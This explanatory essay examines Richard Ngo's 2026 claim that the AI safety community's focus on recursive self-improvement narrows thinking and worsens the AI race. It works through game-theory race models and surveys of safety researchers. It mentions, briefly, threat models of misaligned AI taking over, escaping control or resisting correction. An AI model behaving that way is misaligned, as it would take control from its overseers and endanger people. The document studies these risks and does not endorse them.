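# Richard Ngo's argument that the AI safety community's focus on AGI narrows thinking at AI companies

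## Who is Richard Ngo, and what prompted his June 2026 post?

Richard Ngo is an independent AI researcher who worked at DeepMind and then, until late 2024, at OpenAI. On 18 June 2026 he published a long post on X about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that improves the next AI systems. He argued that the AI safety community had taught itself, and many people at the AI companies, to see the whole future as a contest over RSI. He thinks this belief keeps them from considering better plans and intensifies the race they fear.

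An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon prompted Ngo's post by writing that everything outside the path to recursive self-improvement (RSI) feels like a distraction. Ngo replied that this was an "imagination issue", then wrote the long post. It is on his X account, @RichardMCNgo, and the aggregator Digg has a copy of the text.

roon was describing a feeling, in public and under a pseudonym, and one employee's feeling is poor evidence of how a company plans. But Ngo treated the remark as an example of something he thought was common. His short reply already contains his main idea, that the problem lay in what roon could imagine rather than, as roon had suggested, in how little else mattered.

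### The vocabulary

Most of the words in this dispute come from a small circle, and some of them carry part of the argument with them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets a higher bar. It describes the companies' stated goal as AI "general enough to do anything a human can do", from theoretical physics to handling social situations. An AI that proves theorems and writes most of a company's software, but could not be trusted to run a shop, is AGI to some people and well short of it to others. So two researchers who both expect AGI by 2028 may be expecting quite different things. People in the field call estimates of the years remaining until AGI "timelines".

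The idea of recursive self-improvement is based on the observation that AI research is itself intellectual work. A model that writes code and designs experiments can help build its successor, and if the successor is a better researcher, it will help more with the next one. Whether progress accelerates depends on whether research speeds up faster than the next improvement gets harder. As a hypothetical example, if each generation doubles the speed of research but each improvement needs one and a half times as much work as the last, every round takes three quarters as long as the one before. Even infinitely many rounds would then take only four times as long as the first, though in practice some limit would stop the process long before that. If each improvement instead needs three times as much work, every round takes one and a half times as long as the one before, and progress slows down even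 though AI is doing the research. Both cases are recursive self-improvement, but only the accelerating one is what people call an intelligence explosion, and conflating the two causes a good deal of confusion.

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, forums and organisations that work on catastrophic risk from AI. Much of it grew out of the rationalist movement, which formed around the forum LessWrong and its interest in clearer reasoning, and out of effective altruism, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. The community's central technical problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Members distinguish this from capabilities research, which makes systems more able. Bensinger and colleagues are at the pessimistic end, and expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent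 AI with anything like the methods of 2025. Many others are less pessimistic, and a fair number of them work at the AI companies, which here means mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The community has no membership list, so claims about what it believes, including Ngo's, are hard to check.

Ngo calls the cluster of beliefs he criticises a memeplex. The biologist Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in 1976 for a piece of culture that spreads by copying, as a gene does. A memeplex is a set of memes that spread together and help each other to be adopted and kept. The standard example is a religion whose doctrine gives believers a duty to make converts, which in turn spreads the doctrine. Calling a set of beliefs a memeplex is faintly insulting, and it offers an explanation of why people hold them, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken. The germ theory of disease was also a bundle of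 ideas that supported one another, and it was right.

A hyperstition is a belief that helps make itself true by being believed. The term comes from a group of theorists around the philosopher Nick Land at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, though the mechanism is much older. If enough depositors think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and it fails. In the AI case, the worry is that people who expect a race will join it. This is a stronger charge than the one about memeplexes, because it concerns how a belief changes the world as well as how it spreads. It is also an odd criticism, because a hyperstition that succeeds is no longer false, just as depositors who join a bank run already under way are right to think the bank is in danger.

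The ring comes from J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, in which the dark lord Sauron forges one ring to rule the other rings of power. Some of his enemies want to use it against him. The wiser ones refuse even to hold it, because its power would corrupt anyone who used it, however good their intentions, and they set out to destroy it. Ngo uses the image for the belief, here called the one-ring view, that whoever controls recursive self-improvement controls the future. The comparison implies both that this control decides everything and that wanting it damages the people who want it, though a reader could accept either claim and reject the other.

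### Ngo's career

Ngo grew up between New Zealand and Vietnam and was reading LessWrong in high school, he told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast *Manifold*. He studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and took a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge. In 2018 he joined DeepMind in London as a research engineer working on safety. With Jan Leike, who later helped lead safety research at OpenAI, he worked on early forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a system's behaviour to train it towards what they prefer. The researchers were then applying the method to simulated hopping robots and agents that navigated mazes, and it is now a standard part of making chatbots.

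He told Hsu that everyone at DeepMind was more confused than he had expected about basic questions, such as what AGI means and what the arguments about existential risk rest on. He tried to answer these questions in his 2020 report, *AGI Safety from First Principles*. It sets out the case for worry from scratch, arguing that people may build machines far more intelligent than themselves, that the machines may pursue large goals of their own, that those goals may conflict with human ones, and that humanity may then lose control of its future, much as other species have lost control of theirs to humans. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) interviewed him about the report and about his conversations with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, on how hard alignment is. By then Ngo had left DeepMind, spent a year on a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning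 at Cambridge, and moved to San Francisco.

Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021 after Sam Altman, the chief executive, who wanted an in-house futurist, messaged him on Facebook. He worked on the governance team, forecasting what advanced AI would be able to do and what the risks would be. Ngo told Hsu that he met Altman fairly regularly and had a lot of intellectual freedom, with few of the usual pressures to produce a particular kind of research.

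Ngo resigned from OpenAI on 13 November 2024. Data Center Dynamics reported that his colleague Miles Brundage had resigned three weeks earlier. Meyer (2024) had reported Brundage's departure on 23 October in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. Brundage was also Ngo's boss, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. Ngo told colleagues in a message that there was "no single main driver" of his decision. He still had unanswered questions about "the events of the last twelve months", which made it harder to trust that his work there would do good in the long term. He did not say which events. That period had begun with the OpenAI board firing Altman, who soon returned. Leike and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who together led the company's main long-term safety team, also left during it.

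Another part of the message, which Data Center Dynamics also quoted, suggests that Ngo already suspected that thinking about AGI affects the people who do it, nineteen months before he answered roon in June 2026. OpenAI's mission was to make AGI go well. Ngo thought the "making AGI" half was on track, but he and others had gradually realised how hard it was to contribute to the "go well" half in a robustly positive way. He added that the scale of the prospect "can easily amplify people's biases, rationalizations, and tribalism".

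Since leaving, he has worked independently on alignment, governance and, increasingly, agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals, agents and rational choice are. In December 2025 he published *The Gentle Romance*, a collection of 22 science fiction stories about AI and its effects on people.

### Why people listened, and how many

Richard Ngo wrote one of the AI safety field's better-known statements of the risk from AGI. When he left OpenAI, Transformer called his exit "particularly symbolic" because he was a vocal and influential figure who had worked on safety since long before the subject was fashionable. Most people who say the AI safety community is obsessed with AGI think AGI is far off or the whole idea is muddled, and the community has been answering them for years. But Ngo (2026), in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, says that the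 world is now much closer to building AGI, though he does not expect a "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion that comes from better algorithms without more chips.

He also includes himself in his criticism. In the same essay, he says he went back to an old post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies and found he had downvoted it, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He calls his past self sycophantic. Such admissions make his account of the social pressures more believable, at least for the ones he felt himself.

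Ngo has never worked at Anthropic, and he left OpenAI in November 2024, before AI systems were doing much of the companies' research. He therefore relied on friends, public posts and inference for how OpenAI staff talked about RSI in mid-2026. He also has a stake in the outcome, since the essay recommends agent foundations, the kind of research he now does, as a way of aligning the systems the companies are building. These limits don't make him wrong, but he is a stronger source on how the community's habits formed than on the present state of any one company.

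Within a day or so, the June post had about 102,000 views, 740 likes and 82 reposts. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so fewer people, perhaps far fewer, read the long argument to the end. Those who shared it included the AI researcher Susan Zhang, Clare Birch, and Beff Jezos, the online name of Guillaume Verdon. Verdon helped found effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible and regards the safety community as an opponent. He had his own reasons to enjoy seeing one of that community's members criticise it, so his repost is little evidence of whether its members found the criticism fair.

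These figures are respectable for an essay on the sociology of a research field but small for a platform with hundreds of millions of users. The post was likely to reach people who follow AI closely, but almost nobody else. By comparison, the *Wall Street Journal* covered Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's decision to quit the industry that September over fears that self-improving AI would escape control (Parekh, 2026, *AI: OpenAI's 'Alien Mind' Essay*).

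Ngo returned to the subject in August 2026 with two much longer essays on LessWrong, "What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment" and "What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization". "Pessimization" is his word for the tendency of people and groups to bring about the opposite of their stated goals. The June post is mostly about a way of thinking, while in the August essays he names people, grants and research projects, and gives his account of how safety advocates helped build the AI companies.

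## How does the argument work, step by step?

In his June post, Ngo argues that the AI safety community came to hold a belief about AGI, that this belief narrowed what its members could imagine, and that the plans they then made helped produce the race they feared. His argument contains six claims.

1. Taking AGI seriously became a test of whether someone was a serious and good person. Anyone in the AI safety community who doubted that AGI mattered more than other things risked looking shallow or uncaring.
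2. To people who have accepted AGI on those terms, the whole future seems to run through control of RSI.
3. So even people who are afraid of an AI seizing control can think only of seizing it first. Some would do it through a company they trust, and others through governance, by giving some public body authority over RSI.
4. The belief brings people in and then stifles their other ideas. The stakes attract talented recruits, who learn to treat everything off the path to RSI as a distraction, as roon did.
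5. The belief made the race worse than an ordinary race among Microsoft, Meta and Google would have been.
6. The deadline that excuses all this is vague. People set other plans aside because AGI is a few years away, without saying what would count as its arrival.

Ngo expects AI to become far more capable than it is now. He also doesn't think the belief is purely self-fulfilling, so the issue would not vanish if everyone stopped talking about it. These concessions make his case harder to argue, because he has to show that people can be roughly right about how powerful AI will become and still badly wrong about what follows.

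### The gaps between the steps

A person can take AGI seriously without believing that control of recursive self-improvement decides everything. For example, five companies might reach AGI within months of each other and then improve at a steady pace. The stronger belief also requires assuming that a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up. That depends on whether research speeds up or slows down.

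Suppose two firms follow the same path, one of them six months behind, and the first round of improvement takes each of them a year. If every round takes three quarters as long as the one before, then after three and a half years the leader has finished seven rounds and the follower four. If every round instead takes one and a half times as long as the one before, both have finished two. A six-month lead therefore amounts to more and more progress when research accelerates, though in either case the gap shrinks if the follower can copy the leader's methods. So anyone who holds the one-ring view is betting that research will accelerate, and Ngo's complaint is that many people have stopped noticing that this is a bet.

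The step from there to "seize it first" is even weaker. Someone who believes in the ring can also want to destroy it, as Tolkien's wiser characters do. MIRI wants governments to agree that nobody may build superintelligence. Ngo could answer that the body enforcing such a ban would hold enormous power, so the ban is another attempt to seize control through governance. But an agency that can only forbid things has much less power than the owner of a superintelligence would. If every form of restraint counts as grabbing the ring, the claim is true by definition. Ngo names people he regards as exceptions, so he can't mean "only" literally. The claim is more plausible if it means that most of the community's effort goes into questions of who will be in control and very little into anything else.

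Ngo makes a related criticism of a style of reasoning he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work on superintelligence shaped the field. He describes it as splitting the future into a phase of gathering the means to get what you want and a later phase of using them. He grants that Bostrom's ideas don't require this split, but it helps explain how decent people could end up thinking mainly about control. If they expect the good part of the future to come after a struggle, winning that struggle seems like the responsible thing to work on, and they can put off deciding what to do afterward.

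### What would count as evidence

Each of the six claims is about history, psychology or strategy, and some could easily be true while others are false.

The claim that the community came to treat belief in AGI as a mark of character is partly historical. Dated posts, emails, grant records and the memories of people who were there could support it. The claim that this belief worsened the race is also historical, but it is harder to check because nobody can observe how the 2010s would have gone without the safety community. Comparisons are the best available substitute. One could check whether the large technology companies were already accelerating before OpenAI existed, and whether AI companies with few ties to the safety community are more careful than those with many. If they are no more careful, that would count against Ngo.

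The claims about what people can imagine are psychological, and a fairly simple study could examine them. A researcher could ask a few hundred people, some inside the community and some outside it but equally knowledgeable about AI, to list ways the next thirty years could go well, and then count the answers that don't depend on who controls RSI. A difference between the groups wouldn't show which way the influence runs, since people who already think in terms of decisive contests may be the ones who join. Ngo says the belief both recruits people and stifles them. To show the stifling, a researcher would have to follow the same people from before they joined until some years after. Ngo's own testimony is some evidence of it, but it covers one person who joined young.

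Whether control of RSI decides the future is a strategic question. The answer depends on how much the winner would gain and whether leads grow or shrink, not on anybody's motives. People can therefore share Ngo's doubts about racing without having any theory of the community. For example, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, that its advocates may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. It concludes that racing is not in the racer's own interest. If that is right, Ngo's strategic conclusion would hold even if his account of the community's psychology were wrong.

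### The race in numbers

To see how a belief could make a race worse, suppose two equally good firms are building the same technology, and each can go carefully or fast. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one goes fast, it has an 80% chance. Each firm that goes fast adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so the risk is 10% if one goes fast and 20% if both do.

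The first example is a market where first place is worth 60 and second place 50. If both firms are careful, each can expect 55. If one goes fast while the other stays careful, the fast firm can expect 0.9 × (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50) = 52.2, which is less than 55. If the rival is already going fast, a firm can expect 46.8 by staying careful and 44 by going fast too. Each firm therefore does better by being careful, whatever its rival does.

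Now let first place be worth 100 and second place nothing.

| Prizes and the firm's choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 50, careful | 55 | 46.8 |
| 60 and 50, fast | 52.2 | 44 |
| 100 and 0, careful | 50 | 18 |
| 100 and 0, fast | 72 | 40 |

When the winner takes everything, each firm does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and can each expect 40, even though each could expect 50 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *Against racing to AGI* attributes the same structure to the view it criticises.

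In its simplest form, Ngo's charge is that firms take needless risks because they act on mistaken beliefs about the prizes. If the true prizes are 60 and 50 but both firms believe they are 100 and 0, both will go fast. This creates a one in five chance of disaster and lowers what each firm can expect from 55 to 44.

The example also weakens Ngo's argument. With these probabilities, moving fast becomes the better choice once first place is worth more than about 1.45 times second place, and many ordinary technology markets have a bigger gap than that. Microsoft, Meta and Google could have decided to race over AI for entirely commercial reasons.

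What the one-ring view changes is how much danger a firm will put up with. Write F for the value of first place and S for the value of second. Going fast pays as long as the risk that each fast firm adds is below

0.3(F − S) / (0.8F + 0.2S).

This threshold is about 5% when the prizes are 60 and 50, about 17% when they are 100 and 50 (a lopsided but still commercial market), and 37.5% when they are 100 and 0. Just under that last figure, both firms still go fast, with almost a 75% chance of disaster between them, and each can expect about 12.5, compared with 50 if both had been careful. So Ngo's claim holds up better as a claim about how reckless the race is than about whether there would have been one. A commercial race was perhaps coming anyway, but firms in it would have refused risks that firms accept when they believe the winner takes everything. Whether the real companies followed this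 pattern depends on how the race began.

One objection is that the example values disaster at zero, the same as losing, while people who fear human extinction consider it far worse. In the winner-take-all case with a 10% risk per fast firm, a firm would go carefully if it thought disaster was more than 2.2 times as bad as winning is good. By this arithmetic, the people most worried about AI should be the least willing to race.

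*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a reason why they might race anyway. The usual advice on risky investments that can't be undone is to wait, and to wait longer the more a mistake would cost. When the winner gains a large advantage, fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting. In the paper's model, the players end up deploying "as if the risk were not there", however large the catastrophe. This could happen, for example, if a firm is sure its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system. The firm then faces the same danger whether or not it holds back, so only the prize affects its choice. If it also thinks it is more careful than its rival, it can even regard racing as a safety measure. That is very close to the attitude Ngo describes, in which people who fear a seizure of control conclude that they had better get there first.

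### When expecting a race is enough to cause one

In both versions of the two-firm example, a firm's best choice is the same whatever its rival does. Its expectations about the rival therefore don't affect that choice, so they can't become self-fulfilling unless the numbers are slightly different.

Suppose one fast firm creates a 15% risk of disaster and a second raises it only to 20%, because a single reckless firm is enough to create most of the risk. Let first place be worth 75 and second place 50. If its rival is careful, a firm can expect 62.5 from being careful and 59.5 from going fast. If its rival is fast, it can expect 46.75 from being careful and 50 from going fast. Each firm therefore does best by matching what it expects the other to do, so two firms that trust each other will both be careful, while two that expect a race will both go fast and take the other's speed as proof that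 they were right. The expectation of a race is a hyperstition in the strict sense, because it makes itself true even when both firms judge the value of the prize correctly.

Whether reassurance can stop the race depends on which of these games the companies are playing. It can if they are racing because each expects the other to. If the winner takes everything and the companies choose only once, reassurance is useless or worse, because a company that trusts its rival to be careful can raise its own prospects from 50 to 72 by going fast.

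*Racing to Ruin* (2026), a game-theory paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, examines whether competing AI firms could coordinate a slowdown. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered it in his newsletter and wrote that a successful slowdown needs two things, trust and transparency (Clark 2026, *Import AI 468*). This is mildly encouraging for Ngo because it suggests that the race is not inherent to the technology. It is also a small counterexample to his argument, since a founder of one of the racing companies is telling his readers about ways to slow down.

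### Enmity

Ngo has remarked that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman loathe each other. Such dislike between rivals has been part of formal models of the AI race since 2016, when Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman included it in their paper "Racing to the precipice".

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the basic model. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman then add a number for enmity. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and seeing a rival win safely is worth 1 minus the enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers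 a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The effect is easy to work out for two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader has a capability advantage *d* and chooses a safety level *s*, and *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just under *s* − *d*, which gives it a chance of about *s* − *d* of winning safely. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower, so overtaking is better whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader therefore can't be safer than *d*/*e* without being overtaken, and as long as the advantage is smaller than the enmity, the chance of disaster is 1 − *d*/*e*.

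With an advantage of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 20% at an enmity of 0.25, 60% at 0.5, and 80% at 1. The technology and the teams' skill are the same in all three cases.

Dislike has a similar effect in the two-firm example because it lowers the value of second place. With prizes of 60 for first place and 50 for second, both firms were careful. If each firm disliked the idea of the other winning so much that second place felt worth only 40, both would go fast. The tipping point is 41.25, so dislike that lowers the value of second place by about 9 points is enough to start a race.

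This supports Ngo's view that the race is worse than it had to be, but it weakens his explanation, because two chief executives who detest each other can race without any belief about RSI. He could reply that the belief makes their dislike matter more. People in every industry have rivals they can't stand, but the stakes are higher if you think the rival is about to get control of the future. Both the dislike and the belief may be driving Amodei and Altman, and it is hard to tell from a single pair how much each contributes.

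Bostrom is as central to the safety community as anybody, and in 2016 he was already publishing on how a race could push its participants to skimp on safety. So the community was thinking about AI as a race very early, as Ngo says, but it was also warning people about such a race.

### What if the prize really is winner-take-all?

Ngo's argument depends heavily on the size of the prize. If whoever controls RSI really will control the future, then roon's feeling that everything else is a distraction is a fair reading of the situation, and it is unfair to call it an "imagination issue". Firms that believe the prizes are 100 and 0 would then be correct, rather than suffering from a memeplex. The criticism works only if the one-ring view is false, or if it became true because people believed it, in which case they could have avoided it.

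Belief could change the prizes themselves, as well as what firms expect of each other. Suppose the prizes for first and second place would otherwise be 60 and 50, but investors become convinced that only the leader will matter. They move their money to whichever firm is ahead, the runner-up can no longer pay for chips and staff, and the second prize falls to 40 or less. Governments could have the same effect by giving one national champion privileged access to power and land. The firms are then right to race, and a newcomer who saw only the current prizes would conclude that the belief was accurate. Ngo concedes that the belief is not purely self-fulfilling, which suggests he thinks the advantage of coming first is partly built into the technology and partly due to everyone acting as if it were decisive. He doesn't estimate the proportions, which determine how much good a change of mind could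 do.

Racing would be unwise even if the one-ring view were accurate. In the winner-take-all case, both firms still prefer mutual care to mutual speed, by 50 to 40, so someone who accepts the view has a strong reason to look for agreements that bind both firms. For example, if the prize were 100 and a binding agreement required the winner to give the loser about 41, neither firm would have a reason to go fast. Control of the future is much harder to share than money, because a firm that hands over 41% of it no longer has control. The most damaging feature of the one-ring view may be that it makes rivals treat a prize they could have shared as indivisible.

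### Explaining a belief without refuting it

Much of the June post explains why people hold this belief. They wanted to be serious and good, their friends believed it, and they stood to lose something by doubting it. As with germ theory, these reasons don't make the belief wrong.

An explanation of this kind can still take away a reason for believing something. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees and you discover that the needle is stuck, you lose your reason for thinking the room is 20 degrees, though it still might be. Similarly, if 300 people at the AI companies agree that RSI is decisive, but most of them took the idea from the same few writers and would have lost standing by doubting it, their agreement is much weaker evidence than 300 independent judgements, and might be equivalent to only a handful. Outsiders should therefore be less impressed by insiders' confidence.

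The social history doesn't address the arguments and measurements that the 300 people can point to, however. The quality of any data they have on how much AI speeds up research doesn't depend on who holds it, so Ngo has to respond to it directly. The same kind of explanation also applies to his own side, since a person who has left a company and fallen out with parts of a community has motives for finding that the community was wrong.

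A second weakness is that almost any response from the community fits the theory. Agreement with Ngo supports it, but disagreement fits too, since the belief may have stifled people's ability to see alternatives. Psychoanalysts had the same problem when they took a patient's denial as a sign of repression. Ngo can avoid it by saying in advance what would change his mind, for instance a survey in which people at the AI companies readily described good futures that didn't depend on who won. The strategic claims are easier to test, because someone can show whether leads shrink or grow without having to judge anyone's state of mind.

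Short timelines lead people to ignore slower plans, since a reform that takes ten years looks pointless if AGI will settle everything in three. But short timelines reduce the value of slow plans less than people tend to assume. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI within three years at 70% and thinks a ten-year plan is worthless if it comes. That plan still keeps 30% of its value. If it would do four times as much good as the best quick plan, its expected value is still 1.2 times that of the quick plan. Only near certainty about the date would justify treating everything else as a distraction. Vagueness about AGI makes this worse, because a person who never defines it can stay nearly certain for years. When the date arrives and the systems are impressive but not quite what anyone had in mind, people move the deadline, and the ten-year plan they could have started at the beginning still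 looks too slow.

### Leo Gao's reply

The alignment researcher Leo Gao replied to Ngo that concern about AGI remains essential. The two seem to disagree very little. Ngo expects AI to become far more capable, which is good reason to worry about it. He is criticizing the narrower belief that the future will be decided by who controls recursive self-improvement.

The reply is stronger if concern about AGI can't be separated in practice from the contest over it. If the beliefs form a memeplex, it may be difficult to persuade people to give up the contest while still caring as much about AGI. Readers may conclude that the safety community was wrong about AGI, and some will welcome that conclusion. That mistake could be serious, because few people outside the community worked on catastrophic risk from AI when it was unfashionable, and the community did so because it took AGI seriously. If the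 concern and the contest are easy to separate, Gao and Ngo can both be right, and the community could keep the concern that Gao defends while dropping the assumption that somebody has to win.

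## Is thinking in the AI safety community as uniform as he says?

In May 2026, a month before his post about RSI, Ngo wrote a thread calling AI safety a "fake" field. He meant that the field claims precedence over other work and judges work by its ties to the community. A field can be fake in this sense and still produce excellent research, because the fault lies in how it decides what counts.

Suppose two engineers find the same way to make a model indicate when its answers are uncertain. One does this on a safety fellowship in Berkeley and posts the result on LessWrong. The other works for a hospital and presents it at a medical imaging conference. If Ngo is right, the community will treat the first result as AI safety research and probably never hear of the second. Every discipline does this a little, as when economists mostly cite other economists, so his criticism matters only if the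 community does it more than most, or if it also insists that its own work is more important than everyone else's.

The June post added that one outlook on AGI dominates the community, and that people who doubt it lose moral standing. A group can agree without punishing dissenters, and researchers have collected much more evidence on whether the community agrees than on whether it punishes dissent.

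### What counts as AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition, that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that this doesn't match how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field. For instance, a study of biased hiring software would qualify, but many people in the community would hesitate to call it AI safety. So something besides the aim of reducing harm must help decide what belongs. That may be social ties, as Ngo says, but it may simply be subject matter, such as catastrophic risk.

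Published research on AI safety is certainly broader than the community. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, which they found by searching two academic databases for AI papers that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment and by following citations from 11 influential papers. They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, such as wrong training labels that cause a classifier to fail. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included agents that modify themselves or resist correction and, in a few papers, existential risk.

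Their search terms explain part of this result. "Robust" matches a lot of ordinary machine learning research by people who may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers. The review also left out LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, and the search ended on 1 November 2023. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh were therefore counting work that makes AI safer, while Ngo was talking about people who call themselves the AI safety community. Their result even fits his May thread quite well, because it means a large body of safety research existed outside the group that became known for the subject.

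Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety researchers work with researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as bias. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. In the network of co-authors, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. The links between the groups depended on very few people, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, that share rose to 90.7%.

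Some of the study's other numbers make the community look less closed than that. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used the vocabulary of both fields. Ethics researchers, who aren't known for focusing on AGI, kept 68.2% of their collaborations within their own group, compared with 73.5% for safety researchers. Specialists in general tend to write with others in their field. Co-authorship also doesn't measure what researchers believe, and two people who have written five papers together may disagree completely about when AGI will arrive.

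The most relevant study of the community's beliefs and habits is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024). They examined web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Their example is an imaginary computer science student who, without pressure from anyone, joins a reading group, follows the forums, decides on a career reducing AI risk and ends up at a company building large language models, still reading papers on the same forums in the evenings.

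Later academic writers have used this picture very differently. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes up Ahmed and colleagues' worry that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish enough for strangers to check their claims. *Whose Safety?* (2026) is far more hostile. It calls the community "dynamic, yet insular" and, following the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, connects its intellectual roots to eugenics. Even if that history is right, it doesn't show how much safety researchers agree with one another now.

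### Asking safety researchers what they believe

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports McLean's interviews with 17 safety experts, including Ngo, for the research organisation FAR AI. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024 and covered what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might lead to catastrophe, what the community should do and what mistakes it had made.

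McLean found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Seven people at least partly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Four thought a very fast takeoff was likely once AI could do AI research, and one thought it was unlikely. Some worried more about extreme inequality, or about human institutions slowly losing control, than about a sudden seizure of power.

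The 17 interviews show that dissenters existed and had respectable careers in the field, but we can't use them to estimate how common dissent was, because McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the most pessimistic end of the range was missing. And since the interviews were loosely structured, people who didn't mention a view may still have held it.

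The interviewees' complaints about their own community are more revealing. They often said that it was insular, had too little independent thought, and had fed a race by supporting the leading AGI companies. Much of what Ngo said in 2026 was therefore already familiar two years earlier to experienced people in the field, who were willing to say it to an interviewer. Some of those complaints may have been Ngo's own.

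The best recent numbers come from *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026), which reports the answers of 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk in February 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual jobs, better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
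|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |

The respondents agree closely about when AGI will arrive but disagree widely about how dangerous it is. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% should favor quite different actions from someone who puts it at 95%, so it would be strange to say they share an orthodoxy.

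The agreement on dates is unusual, though. One commenter compared the results with the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The middle half of their median dates for the full automation of work ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120. Later dates are to be expected, since full automation is a higher bar than 90% of jobs and AI improved a great deal between the two surveys. But it is harder for these differences to explain why the middle half of the dates spans at least 75 years in the 2023 survey and only five in the other.

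The respondents' priorities offer evidence both for and against Ngo's view. The strongest agreement was that the community should do more about "AI-enabled human takeover", in which people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state; 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort there. They leaned very slightly towards spending less on takeover by misaligned AI, which for years had been the community's main concern, and only 15% put technical safety research among their top three areas for significant extra resources. The community's leaders would probably not have moved so far if its orthodoxy were rigid. But they moved towards the question of who will be in control, and Ngo thinks the community's thinking is too narrowly focused on that question. On the other hand, the next most popular cause was "better futures", work on making the future good as well as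 avoiding catastrophe, which is a kind of thinking he says the community neglects.

Several readers objected to calling these 59 people the leaders of AI safety. One complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by central proponents of those ideas, polled them and then reported that leaders agreed. He guessed that the group represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. An organiser agreed that the summit had selected for such views, but said that attendees' votes had decided which memos got attention and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading them. Another commenter listed groups with their own outlooks: MIRI, the campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and people who study social and multi-agent risks.

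An informal 2026 poll of 125 readers of Scott Alexander's blog, which many rationalists follow, also found similar dates across occupations. Putera, who summarised it, noted that people in forecasting, policy and safety gave the earliest median, 2028, for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Those working on capabilities or research, who are closest to building the systems, thought it would take about twice as long as the other AI workers did. The sample was small and self-selected.

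### Uncertainty inside a model

Another criticism is that this variety is the wrong kind. The blogger Venkatesh Rao has been friendly with the rationalists for almost twenty years without joining them. Rao (2026) argues in *EA Safety* that the movement is well practised at expressing uncertainty within a model but much less comfortable with uncertainty about the model itself. Someone can lower a probability from 80% to 60% and feel humble without ever asking whether they are thinking about the right question.

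The summit survey is a fair illustration. Respondents could write 2027 or 2045, but any answer treats AGI as an event with a date. A few people challenged the questions. One wondered how much control most of us have over our time even today, which makes "permanent disempowerment" hard to define. Another pointed out that AGI could arrive many years before it spreads through the economy.

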